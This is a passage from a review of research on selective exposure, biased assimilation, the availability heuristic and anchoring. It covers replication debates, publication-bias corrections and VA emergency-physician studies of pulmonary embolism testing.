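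The effect also varied widely around the average. Across the 300 separate groups that Hart and colleagues analysed, it ranged from −1.50, a strong preference for opposing information, to 3.32. Several conditions helped explain this variation.

| Condition | Stronger preference for agreeable information | Weaker or reversed preference |
|---|---|---|
| Link to lasting values, such as views on abortion | Strong link: d = 0.51 | Weak link: d = 0.24 |
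| Personality | Closed-minded: d = 0.69 | Open-minded: d = 0.11 |
| Confidence in one's view | Low: d = 0.45 | High: d = 0.23 |
| Quality of the information on offer | High: d = 0.41 | Low: d = 0.00 |
| Which side's information is more useful for the task | One's own: d = 0.54 | The other side's: d = −0.39 |

Most of these differences suggest that people are protecting themselves from discomfort. They avoid opposing information when it comes from an expert and might be right, and they avoid it more when they doubt their own position. But people can also put usefulness ahead of comfort, and those who expect to debate an issue tend to choose the other side's arguments. A decision aid might therefore get people to read opposing evidence by giving them a task that requires it.

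Because comparisons between studies can mislead, Hart and colleagues repeated the analysis using only studies that varied the condition within the study, and found a similar pattern for all five conditions. The personality figures are the least secure, since they come from 12 groups. People choosing information about something that would affect their own lives were also at least as selective as everyone else.

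Publication bias does not seem to explain the result. A plot of effect sizes against sample sizes showed no sign of missing studies, and the few dissertations and theses in the collection reported larger effects than the journal articles did. This lack of bias is probably because researchers have argued about selective exposure since the 1960s, which gave editors grounds to publish null results.

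The number of options also affects whether people choose evidence they agree with. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which people preferred information that supported their view when they had ten items to choose from, but preferred opposing information when they had only two. With one item on each side, people may want to seem or feel fair. A page of search results looks more like the longer list, so a search tool that puts opposing articles near the top might have some effect.

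Chaxel and colleagues also asked when people begin to prefer supporting evidence. In three studies of consumer choices, participants considered products such as a digital camera or a stay at a resort hotel, and moved an unmarked slider to show which way they were leaning. They then selected user reviews to read. They favoured reviews that supported their preferred option only after they had decided. Before that, many said they had aimed for a balance of positive and negative reviews. But both before and after deciding, they judged the reviews they read in favour of the option they preferred.

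Other researchers have found selective reading before a decision. Chaxel and colleagues suspected that participants in those studies had committed themselves when asked for a "preliminary decision". If they are right, software that asks users for an early decision could make their later search more one-sided. Software that only balances what undecided users read might achieve little, because those users already read both sides and distort the evidence afterwards.

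Laboratory studies also leave out much of people's everyday exposure to information. Freedman and Sears argued in 1965 that people mostly encounter information they agree with because their surroundings supply it, whether or not they would have chosen it. Friends, local newspapers and workplaces can all supply such information, and so might a chatbot that tends to agree with its user.

### Rating evidence unequally

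People who have read both sides can still judge them by different standards. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and selected 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared rates in neighbouring states with and without it.

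Each student read two studies, one concluding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. The researchers varied which method was paired with which conclusion, so that each method supported deterrence for some students and contradicted it for others. For each study, the students first saw a card with the result, then a description of the method with criticisms. They rated how well each study had been conducted and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8.

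In an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) reprinted the average ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study. They put these next to results from their own repeat of the experiment, which they ran online with 118 people in 2014.

| Raters | Study supporting deterrence | Study contradicting deterrence | Gap in favour of own side |
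|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 | 3.1 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −0.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The later participants gave higher ratings overall, but the gaps in their ratings were about as large as those of the students 35 years earlier. Ratings of how convincing the studies were showed the same pattern. Bardolph and Coulson (2018), in *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence*, also found this pattern when 141 students rated short arguments about animal testing or the death penalty.

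*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018), the largest summary of such experiments, combined 51 studies on US politics with 18,815 participants in total. In every study, the researchers gave people information that was matched except for which side it favoured. Some studies used the method of Lord, Ross and Lepper. Others followed an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans judged the same welfare policy more favourably when they believed their own party supported it.

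The average correlation between political agreement and a favourable judgement was 0.245, equivalent to a d of about 0.5. It was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). The effect varied widely, and Ditto and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in a particular setting could be anywhere from about zero to 0.49. Published studies averaged 0.266 and unpublished ones 0.139. A statistical check found no publication bias, but that difference is a good reason to treat the overall average as a little high.

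The evidence for unequal ratings is strong, but how much harm they do is less clear, since a person can think poorly of a study and still change their mind a little because of it. Lord later worked with Lepper and Preston on an instruction to consider the opposite, meant to make such ratings fairer.

### Moving further apart

Lord, Ross and Lepper became famous for a more alarming finding, that the same mixed evidence seemed to push supporters and opponents of the death penalty further apart, an effect known as polarisation. After reading both studies, supporters reported becoming more supportive, by an average of 1.5 points, and opponents reported becoming more opposed, by 1.7 points.

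In the original data, the two sides diverged only after the students had read the details and criticisms of a study. When they had seen only its result, both sides reported moving towards that result. For example, the finding that the death penalty deterred murder moved supporters by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4 points towards favouring it.

The bigger problem was that students estimated how much their own views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, several research teams have since repeated the experiment and compared people's views before and after reading the evidence, and none of those comparisons found polarisation. In Guess and Coppock's own repeat, supporters reported moving 2.6 points towards the death penalty and opponents 3.1 points away from it, but the same people's answers before and after did not show this divergence. People may say that evidence has strengthened their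 view when they mean that they still hold it. Anyone testing a decision aid should therefore measure users' beliefs before and after they use it, rather than ask whether it changed them.

The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group, because every student read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock fixed this by randomly assigning people to read two studies that supported deterrence, two that contradicted it, two inconclusive ones or some combination. According to the later *Errata*, 686 people took part. On a seven-point scale, belief in deterrence was about one point higher among people who read two supportive studies than among those who read two contradictory ones. The difference was nearly the same for supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

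Their attitudes to the death penalty itself shifted less, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. That makes sense, because a person can oppose executions on moral grounds even if they deter murder.

Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments on other divisive topics. One began about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some saw graphs that appeared to link strict gun laws with more gun deaths and injuries. Among people who had favoured stricter laws, support fell by about 8 percentage points. Most of the other effects in that experiment were too small to distinguish from zero.

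The other experiment tested videos about the minimum wage on 1,169 people. Compared with people who saw one video from each side, supporters of a higher minimum raised their preferred minimum wage by about $1.40 after two videos in favour and lowered it by about $1.70 after two against. Opponents moved in the same directions, by about $0.60 and $0.70.

Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was close to zero. Guess and Coppock acknowledged that averages can't rule out a minority who moved the other way, and noted that some earlier experiments, including one on vaccines, did find such reactions. Even so, polarisation in response to evidence now looks rare, although unequal ratings of evidence are common.

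This is only partly reassuring. If both sides move one point in the same direction, they disagree as much as they did before. Unequal ratings may also affect what people conclude. In Bardolph and Coulson's study, participants' views shifted both towards the side whose arguments they had overrated and towards the side whose arguments other students had judged to be better.

Bardolph and Coulson also had to correct for regression to the mean. Extreme answers are partly chance, so people who give them tend to give less extreme ones the next time. Participants' views drifted towards the middle of the scale even on a topic they had read nothing about. Without this comparison, a researcher could mistake the drift for open-mindedness.

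### When doubt is reasonable

A short calculation shows how unequal ratings can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor has read several good trials and is 90% sure that a treatment works. Before seeing the result of a new study, the doctor thinks the study is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound study has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer, and a flawed one has a 50% chance.

If the study reports that the treatment doesn't work, the doctor should think again about its quality:

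- Chance that a sound study reports no benefit: (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18
- Chance that a flawed study reports no benefit: 0.5
- Chance that a study reporting no benefit is sound: 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.5) ≈ 26%
- Chance that a study reporting a benefit is sound: 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

The doctor therefore has good reason to give an otherwise identical study a much lower rating when its result contradicts what the doctor believes. A colleague who has good grounds to be only 10% sure that the treatment works should rate the two studies the other way round. Their ratings would resemble those of the students in 1979, although neither has made a mistake.

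Both doctors should still adjust their confidence in the treatment. Allowing for the chance that it is flawed, a new study has a 70% chance of being right, so its result has a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3. A report of no benefit should lower the doctor's confidence from 90% to about 79% and the colleague's from 10% to about 5%. If another study of the same kind then finds a benefit, the two results cancel out and both doctors return to their original confidence, so they do not polarise even though they rate the studies unequally.

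Judging evidence by prior beliefs becomes an error if people count those beliefs twice. Suppose the doctor decides that the unwelcome study is 26% likely to be sound and the welcome one 62%, then uses those figures to weight their results. The results no longer cancel out, and the doctor's confidence rises from 90% to about 95%. The colleague, making the same mistake, falls from 10% to about 5%, so the two have moved further apart after reading balanced evidence.

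Even people who reason well can polarise. Guess and Coppock pointed out that Bayes' rule allows this if people disagree about how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. For example, someone who thinks a company hides its products' dangers might treat a reassuring company report as a further sign of a cover-up. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, likewise concluded that some biases in how people use research do not break any rule of good reasoning.

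This defence holds only if the doctor's starting figure was justified. If the 90% came from reading only favourable trials, the calculation would be correct but the doctor would still be too sure. Selective reading can therefore have a lasting effect on people's judgement even when they weigh each new study properly. A decision aid might correct this by giving them a fair summary of the earlier evidence, but not by improving their ratings of individual studies.

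### Telling bias from good reasons

Ditto and colleagues tried to limit the problem by including only studies with closely matched information and excluding those that measured only a general attitude. But they accepted that prior beliefs are very hard to rule out completely. The doctor's example shows why, since even a rating of a study's quality alone can reasonably depend on its result.

One useful test is to have people judge a study's method before they learn what it found. If they approve of the method and then find flaws in it after an unwelcome result, the result must have changed their judgement. That change doesn't prove bias, since the doctor's rating fell from 50% to 26% for good reason. Researchers also need to separate what people believe from what they want to be true. A person who opposes the death penalty might suspect, with regret, that it deters murder. That belief gives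 them a reason to doubt a study that finds no deterrence, but wanting the study to be correct is no reason to trust it.

*Of preferences and priors* combined these two ideas in four studies with 4,010 participants. Some participants rated politically relevant research before they knew whether they would like the result, and their ratings served as a benchmark for those who already knew. Preferences and prior beliefs independently shifted the ratings. The effect of preferences is some of the clearest evidence that part of biased assimilation is a real error. It is not conclusive, because some of the apparent effect of preferences could come from beliefs that the survey questions failed to capture.

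Judging a study's method before seeing its result may also reduce bias. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, a dissertation by Celniker (2022), states this conclusion in its title. Software could do this fairly easily by showing a study's design and asking for a rating before revealing the result.

Another approach is to calculate how far people ought to change their minds and compare that with how far they do. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, tried this with 1,096 psychologists. They read summaries of published findings that other researchers were about to retest, and estimated the size of each effect and how likely it was to be more than trivial. Between a year and 18 months later, they read the replication results and gave new estimates.

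The psychologists changed their minds substantially and in the right direction, but by less than a Bayesian model required, whether the new results should have raised or lowered their confidence. This pattern fits a general tendency to give too little weight to new information at least as well as it fits loyalty to famous findings, although sceptics can also become attached to their doubts.

The model may also have overstated how much psychologists should have changed their beliefs. Some would have known of other research on the same effects, which would justify a smaller change. Others may have doubted that a replication was a fair test of the original. McDiarmid argued that such doubts are easier to defend if people raise them before they know the result, which is the same principle as judging the method first.

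*Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which American adults judged scientific findings and expert recommendations on policy. Biased assimilation was strongest for attitudes that people held with strong moral conviction. The more they saw an issue in moral terms, the more highly they rated evidence for their own side. Feeling strongly that a policy is right or wrong is not evidence about whether it works, so conviction seems to have made them less critical of welcome evidence.

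This fits the finding that people more strongly prefer reading material that agrees with them when an issue is linked to their values. But people with strong moral convictions may also have read more about an issue or been surer of the facts beforehand, so their higher ratings could partly reflect prior beliefs. There was little sign that the effect spread to general attitudes towards science and scientists, even among people with the strongest convictions.

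## Judging frequency by what comes to mind

The availability heuristic works only if people can quickly sense how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) first tested this in *Availability*. They gave 28 students categories such as flowers and Russian novelists. For some categories, the students had seven seconds to guess how many examples they could list in two minutes. For others, they wrote the list. Across 16 categories, the average guess correlated at 0.93 with the average length of the lists. People apparently have a good sense of how much they can recall, but their judgements of frequency go wrong when the examples they can recall are not representative.

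### Letters at the start of a word

Most people find it easier to think of words that start with K, such as "kitchen", than words with K in third place, such as "ask". But in a typical English text, K is the third letter about twice as often as the first. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to compare the two positions for K, L, N, R and V, ignoring words of fewer than three letters. All five letters are more common in third place, but 105 people judged most of them to be more common in first place. For each letter, the median estimate was that it came first twice as often as third. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

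Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the task with volunteers from 20 participant pools and an online sample. About 2,900 people answered, according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications. They again favoured the first position, with a d of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.54). Because there was only one group, d here is the average answer's distance from "equally often", divided by the spread of answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 69% of people wrongly favoured the first position, the same share as in 1973.

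The error is therefore real, but its cause is less certain. Lopes and Oden pointed out in 1991 that 12 of the 20 consonants are more common in first place than in third, so the five in the experiment were unusual. Someone who knows that consonants tend to come first, but doesn't know about K in particular, would sensibly answer "first" every time. Testing more people would not answer this objection, because it concerns the choice of letters.

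Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tried a wider range. In three studies, 581 students in Germany and Austria judged whether letters came first or second more often in German words. There were 13 letters, including vowels. Other students had to produce words with each letter in each position, and they generally found it easier when the letter came first. If ease of recall determined the judgements, people should have favoured the first position for nearly every letter. Instead, their answers rose and fell with the true frequencies, but less steeply. Sedlmeier and colleagues predicted them with a formula that pulls every answer 70% of the way towards an even split:

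- Estimated share in first position = actual share − 0.7 × (actual share − 50%)
- R, which comes first 20% of the time: 20 + (0.7 × 30) = 41%
- G, which comes first 99% of the time: 99 − (0.7 × 49) ≈ 65%

This is a kind of regression to the mean, which can shrink a difference but not reverse it. In English, K comes first about 33% of the time, so the formula predicts an estimate of 45%, but the median answer in 1973 was 67%. Regression therefore cannot explain the English result, and ease of recall explains the German one poorly. The results may differ partly because the language changed, or because the comparison was with second place instead of third.

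In another test, which did not depend on a choice of letters, Tversky and Kahneman showed 54 people two patterns of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two. They asked how many paths led from top to bottom through one cross in each row. Both patterns have 512 paths (8³ and 2⁹), but 46 people saw more in the three-row pattern, where a path is short and easy to picture. The median estimates were 40 for the three-row pattern and 18 for the nine-row pattern.

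Their 1974 article describes another experiment, in which people heard a list of names and judged whether it had more men or women. They tended to choose the sex whose names were more famous, even though the list had fewer of them. This is better evidence than the letter task because the researchers controlled everything people heard, and a general rule about names could not have produced the mistake.

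### Estimates of causes of death

Outside the laboratory, people collect their examples over a lifetime from friends, newspapers and films. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, studied how this affects people's estimates of the frequency of 41 causes of death in the United States. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, compared 106 pairs of causes, saying which cause in each pair killed more people and how many times more.

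The students usually chose correctly when one cause of death was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some large errors. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose strokes. Their average answer was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which in fact killed 20 times as many.

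In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, Lichtenstein and colleagues told some of them that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and others that electrocution killed 1,000. The students who were given the larger number made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, probably because it acted as an anchor. The table shows their average estimates for some of the causes, using the geometric mean to limit the influence of huge guesses. It also shows how many deaths from each cause the local newspaper reported on 184 days of 1975.

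| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | 5 | 331 | 0 |
| Fireworks | 6 | 331 | 0 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

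People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so that a true range of 5 to 738,000 deaths a year shrank to 128 to 25,900 in their estimates. This was the most obvious pattern, and it has little to do with how dramatic a cause is. Measles and fireworks got the same estimate, although one is a childhood disease and the other makes a good news story. Errors can easily produce this pattern when people know little about a number, because a guess about a cause that kills five people a year can be too high by far more than it can be too low.

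The other, more famous pattern is that people gave much higher estimates for some causes of death than for others that were about equally common. Tornadoes and lightning killed similar numbers, but the estimate for tornadoes was five times as high. Lichtenstein and colleagues compared the estimate for each cause with a curve fitted to all the answers. Estimates were relatively high for tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer, and relatively low for asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, strokes and heart disease.

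The students' estimate for homicide was less than half the true figure, and was high only relative to their estimates for equally common causes of death. Later writers often wrongly summarised this as people overestimating homicide.

### News, acquaintances and rough knowledge

Rough knowledge can explain why the range shrank, but not why the estimates for tornadoes and lightning were so far apart. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage was responsible. The newspaper they examined reported almost ten times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common, and it never mentioned a death from diabetes. The more deaths it reported from a cause, the higher the estimate for that cause tended to be relative to the curve, with a correlation of nearly 0.6.

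Another possible explanation is that sensational deaths might be easier to remember even if the news covered all deaths equally. The students' experience was also unusual, because young people know fewer people who have died of strokes or diabetes and more who have died in car accidents. A correlation across 40 causes of death cannot separate these explanations, since the same kinds of death tend to be violent, well reported and common among the young.

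In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) re-examined the original figures and searched for replications. Two replications, one with 45 people in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland, had collected both estimates and measures of media coverage. Pachur classified 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and compared how each ranked in the media, in people's estimates and in the official statistics.

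Media coverage favoured dramatic causes of death in all three countries, but people's estimates did so only in the American data from 1978. The German and Swiss results were nearly five times more likely if estimates did not differ between dramatic and undramatic causes than if they did. Most other studies that collected estimates without measuring media coverage did not show the difference either.

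Pachur found that people's estimates of how common each cause of death was followed the number of deaths from that cause they could recall among their own acquaintances. Once Pachur controlled for these recalled deaths and the true frequencies, media coverage predicted the estimates only in the 1978 data.

The result is consistent with the availability heuristic, because people are still judging from remembered examples. But it suggests that they partly discount examples they know only from the news. That would be sensible, because deaths among acquaintances matched the official statistics somewhat better than news coverage did. The newer samples are small, and comparing ranks could miss errors in the size of people's estimates. Even so, the popular claim that the news distorts people's sense of what kills them is now supported mostly by one study from the 1970s. Software that filtered out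 sensational stories might make people less worried without making their estimates more accurate.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also tried telling people about the bias. They showed students earlier participants' wrong answers for 19 pairs of causes and asked for better ones. They explained to 29 of the students how publicity and memorable cases can mislead, and asked them to allow for this. The other 27 got no explanation. About 54% of the answers from students given the explanation were closer to the truth than the earlier ones, compared with 52% from the others. People given this kind of explanation learn that an estimate may be wrong, but they still have to guess by how much.

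### The number of examples or the ease of recalling them

None of these experiments shows whether people judge frequency by how many examples they recall or by how easily the examples come to mind. Someone estimating the local divorce rate who thinks of ten divorced couples in a minute has recalled many examples and done so easily, so either could have shaped the estimate. Tversky and Kahneman defined availability as ease of recall, but they measured it by counting the examples people produced. Sedlmeier and colleagues complained that the heuristic was vague enough to fit either interpretation.

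The difference matters for correcting the bias. If people judge by the number of examples they recall, they need a better sample. If they judge by how easy recall feels, asking them for more examples could backfire, because a longer search feels harder.

In 1991 Schwarz and colleagues separated the effect of how many examples people recall from the effect of how easily they recall them. They asked some people to describe six occasions when they had been assertive and others to describe twelve, then asked them all to rate how assertive they were. Most people can easily think of six examples but struggle to find twelve. The people asked for twelve had more evidence of their own assertiveness, yet they rated themselves as less assertive. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people had taken the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

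In a further experiment, participants heard background music that they could blame for the difficulty. The music changed the pattern of ratings, as would be expected if people had been treating the difficulty as information about themselves. This result is harder to explain by the number of examples alone.

The main finding can be explained in other ways. People who search for twelve examples might lower their ratings because they also remember times when they gave in. The samples were also small. Schimmack (2021), in *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, a critical reanalysis published as a blog post, noted that the first experiment had 36 participants and its result fell just short of statistical significance. The second experiment was larger, and its result was clearly significant. In the third, which used music, the key comparisons involved about 20 people each, and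 none was significant on its own.

### A positive average and two failed replications

Hundreds of later experiments used the same design with other topics, from public transport to the risk of disease. *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) combined 582 effects from 142 papers. In conditions where researchers meant to repeat the original design and the judgement was about the thing recalled, the average correlation was 0.253 (a d of about 0.5). In conditions where they expected the effect to weaken or reverse, for example because participants could attribute the difficulty of recall to something else, the average was −0.178.

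Weingarten and Hutchinson also tested whether the feeling of ease was responsible for the effect, using studies that had asked people how easy they found the task. It accounted for about half of the effect. The rest came from something the studies had not measured, so even on the most favourable reading, felt ease is only part of the explanation.

Two large replications of the assertiveness experiment found no effect. Yeager and colleagues (2019) ran it on a nationally representative sample of 1,325 Americans, and it was the only one of the 12 experiments in their project that failed to replicate. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) tried it with 661 people, after three studies in which the ease of recalling details had not affected how confident eyewitnesses were. In three of these four studies, people who had to produce more examples found the task harder, but their judgements were no different.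 If the groups were equal in size, the published test statistics correspond to an effect size (d) of about 0.06 for the American sample and 0.09 for Groncki and colleagues' replication.

Publication bias can produce exactly this combination of results. Suppose the true effect is zero, and journals publish only statistically significant results in the expected direction. Chance alone will make a few studies significant, and the smaller the study, the larger its effect has to be:

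- 25 people in each group: d must be at least 0.57
- 650 people in each group: d must be at least 0.11

The typical published study of ease of retrieval had about 50 participants. If there were no true effect, and studies of this size were published only when they found a significant effect in the predicted direction, the average d in a meta-analysis of them would still be above 0.57. A large replication published whatever its result would find a d near zero.

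Researchers can use the same pattern to correct the average. They plot each study's effect against its standard error, a measure of its imprecision, then fit a line through the points and read off the effect it predicts for a perfectly precise study. This method, called PET, tends to underestimate real effects. The usual advice is therefore that if the PET estimate differs from zero, researchers should switch to PEESE, a curved version that gives a higher estimate.

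| Data and method | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|
| 2018 data, no correction | 0.25 |
| 2018 data, PET | 0.10 |
| 2018 data, PEESE | 0.19 |
| 2018 data, PET with more weight on larger studies | 0.01 |
| 2021 collection of published tests, PET with more weight on larger studies | −0.02 |

Weingarten and Hutchinson's PET estimate was above zero, so they followed the advice to switch to the higher figure, 0.19. Schimmack objected that seven results from fewer than ten people each had tilted the line. Six of them came from one dissertation on children, which had split a sample of 198 into tiny groups. When Schimmack gave larger studies more weight, the PET estimate fell to almost zero, which removed the reason for switching. The disagreement over whether the effect exists is therefore largely about how much a few very small studies should count.

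Weingarten and Hutchinson had checked that leaving out the dissertation and the large American study barely changed their average, but that average was uncorrected. By contrast, a few large samples dominate Schimmack's weighted estimate, so Schimmack also assembled a new collection of 128 published tests, using only the main result of each. About 83% of them were significant. Schimmack estimated that the true success rate of such experiments was nearer 8%, based on how many results had only just reached significance. Such methods rely on assumptions about which results go unpublished, so neither figure of zero is exact, but both agree with the two large replications, which need no correction.

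A real effect might survive in some settings. People have firm, long-standing views of their own assertiveness, and one awkward writing task may not shift them. Weingarten and Hutchinson found smaller effects when people recalled things about themselves. The strongest remaining results that Schimmack identified were about less familiar matters, such as how expensive a shop is or how well someone remembers a particular New Year's Eve. No one seems to have repeated those experiments in large, preregistered studies.

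There is therefore fairly strong evidence that a lopsided set of remembered examples distorts judgements of frequency. People reliably make the letter error, and they misjudge lists of names they have only just heard. The evidence that a feeling of ease causes the distortion is much weaker. A doctor who has just diagnosed a rare condition has a recent case in mind whether or not it feels easy to recall, and in either case a display of how often the condition occurs would supply the information that memory lacks. There is less reason to build software that tries to change how easy recall feels, for example by asking users for twelve reasons instead of six.

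## Emergency physicians and pulmonary embolism

Hospital records show who ordered which test and when, so they may reveal whether a recent case or a first impression swayed a physician. Two studies looked for such effects in records from 2011 to 2018 from the emergency departments of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. Both studies concerned pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung that can cause shortness of breath. Physicians look for it mainly with a blood test called D-dimer or a CT scan of the chest.

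### Testing after a recent case

In *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, Ly (2021) examined whether physicians tested more of their patients for pulmonary embolism after diagnosing a case. The study covered 416,720 visits for shortness of breath to 7,370 physicians at 104 hospitals. The physicians ordered at least one of the two tests at 9.0% of visits and diagnosed an embolism at about 1.2%.

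Ly used an event study, which lines up records around an event instead of by calendar date. Day zero was the day a physician diagnosed an embolism. Ly split the 60 days on either side into ten-day periods and compared the testing rate in each with the rate in the ten days just before the diagnosis. The analysis compared physicians with themselves, so differences between cautious and relaxed physicians could not produce the result. Ly also adjusted for patients' risk factors, such as a fast pulse, cancer, recent surgery and earlier clots.

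In the first ten days after a diagnosis, testing of breathless patients rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), or about 15% of the usual rate. This is roughly one extra test for every 70 patients. A physician who saw ten breathless patients in the ten days after each diagnosis would order one extra test for about every seven embolisms diagnosed.

Ly ran several checks on this result. Embolism testing did not change significantly after physicians diagnosed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), though it should have risen if any serious chest diagnosis made them more cautious. Thyroid tests and hand X-rays did not become more common after an embolism, as would be expected if physicians had started ordering more of everything. The patients' age, sex, ethnicity and recorded risk factors also stayed much the same. Patients cannot sue VA physicians for malpractice in civil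 court, so fear of lawsuits is a less likely explanation than it would be elsewhere.

A run of busy shifts could also change how physicians test, but it would explain Ly's result only if it began just after an embolism diagnosis, and there is no obvious reason why it should. In *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) found that physicians in a San Francisco emergency department ordered common tests more often and rare tests less often when they had a heavier workload.

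### Whether the extra tests were mistakes

Ly could not say whether physicians were overtesting after a diagnosis or had been undertesting before it. A low yield from the extra tests, meaning that very few found an embolism, would normally suggest overtesting. But the event-study design makes it useless to compare yields before and after day zero. The period before day zero contains no embolism diagnosis by definition, so any embolism found later would make the yield appear to improve, even if the physician's judgement had stayed the same.

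Morgenstern (2022), an emergency physician, argued in *Empirical evidence of the availability bias in emergency medicine* that the increase in testing must have harmed patients, because a physician's recent experience has no bearing on the next patient's risk. A reader replied that a vivid case might correct a physician who had been underestimating the risk. Morgenstern then accepted that the study cannot show which level of testing was better, but remained almost certain that less testing was better, because other research has found that physicians test for embolism too often.

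A recent case does carry some information. Suppose a physician has seen 1,000 breathless patients, 12 of whom had an embolism, and has nothing else to go on. The next patient has one too:

- Estimated rate before this patient: 12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.20%
- Estimated rate after this patient: 13 ÷ 1,001 ≈ 1.30%

The estimate should rise by about 8% and return to 1.20% only after about 80 more patients without an embolism. The average physician in the study saw 56.5 breathless patients in two and a half years, so seeing that many would take more than three years. A physician with few past patients should react more strongly, and one who knows the published statistics should react less. In general, though, a justified reaction to one case would fade slowly, whereas a reaction to a fresh memory might end within days.

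Morgenstern used this difference to argue that the physicians had not simply learnt to recognise embolisms, since learning should last and the increase had disappeared after ten days. The evidence that it disappeared is weak. Ly found no significant increase in any later ten-day period, but the confidence intervals were wide enough to include the original 1.4 points. Over the full 60 days after a diagnosis, testing was 0.87 points higher than in the 60 days before it (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.28). If the increase had been confined to the first ten days, the 60-day figure would have been only about 0.23 points (1.38 ÷ 6), assuming a steady flow of patients and a flat testing rate beforehand. The increase may therefore have lasted longer than ten days, which would make learning a more plausible explanation.

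Recent cases are much better evidence about the next patient when a disease is contagious. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a physician who had seen several infected patients that week had good reason to suspect the virus in the next one. Even then, the case report *You Only Find What You Look for* warns that physicians may be more likely to misdiagnose patients whose symptoms overlap with those of COVID-19. Embolisms are not contagious, and Ly adjusted for the month and year, so clusters of cases probably explain little of the increase.

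### When the triage note names heart failure

The second study examined first impressions that came from a triage nurse. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, analysed 108,019 visits by patients with diagnosed congestive heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can itself cause breathlessness, so physicians had to consider both heart failure and pulmonary embolism. Before the physician saw the patient, the nurse recorded the reason for the visit. Most notes mentioned only shortness of breath, but 4.1% also mentioned heart failure. The diagnosis was already in every patient's record, so these notes mainly made it more prominent.

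Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same physician and adjusted for the patients' recorded characteristics.

| Outcome | Note named heart failure | Note did not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time from arrival to that test | 90.4 min | 74.9 min | 15.5 min (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% | 6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
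| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

The 30-day figures provide a standard that the availability study lacked. Embolism rates over the next month did not differ significantly between patients whose notes named heart failure and the other patients. If such a note were a good sign that a patient had no clot, the first group should have had fewer embolisms. A small difference remains possible. But physicians tested these patients about a third less often (4.6 ÷ 13.4), and if their risk had also been a third lower, their 30-day rate would have been about 0.38 percentage points lower, which is outside the confidence interval.

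This reasoning assumes that an embolism found within 30 days was already there during the emergency visit. Ly and colleagues stated this assumption, but their raw counts make it look doubtful. Emergency physicians found 2 of 43 embolisms during the visit when the note mentioned heart failure, and 231 of 1,081 when it did not. Almost four in five embolisms in the second group were therefore found later, and some of those patients may have developed the clot after the visit, for example during a hospital stay. The evidence for delayed diagnosis also comes from very few patients, since at the second group's rate physicians would have found about 9 of the 43 embolisms instead of 2.

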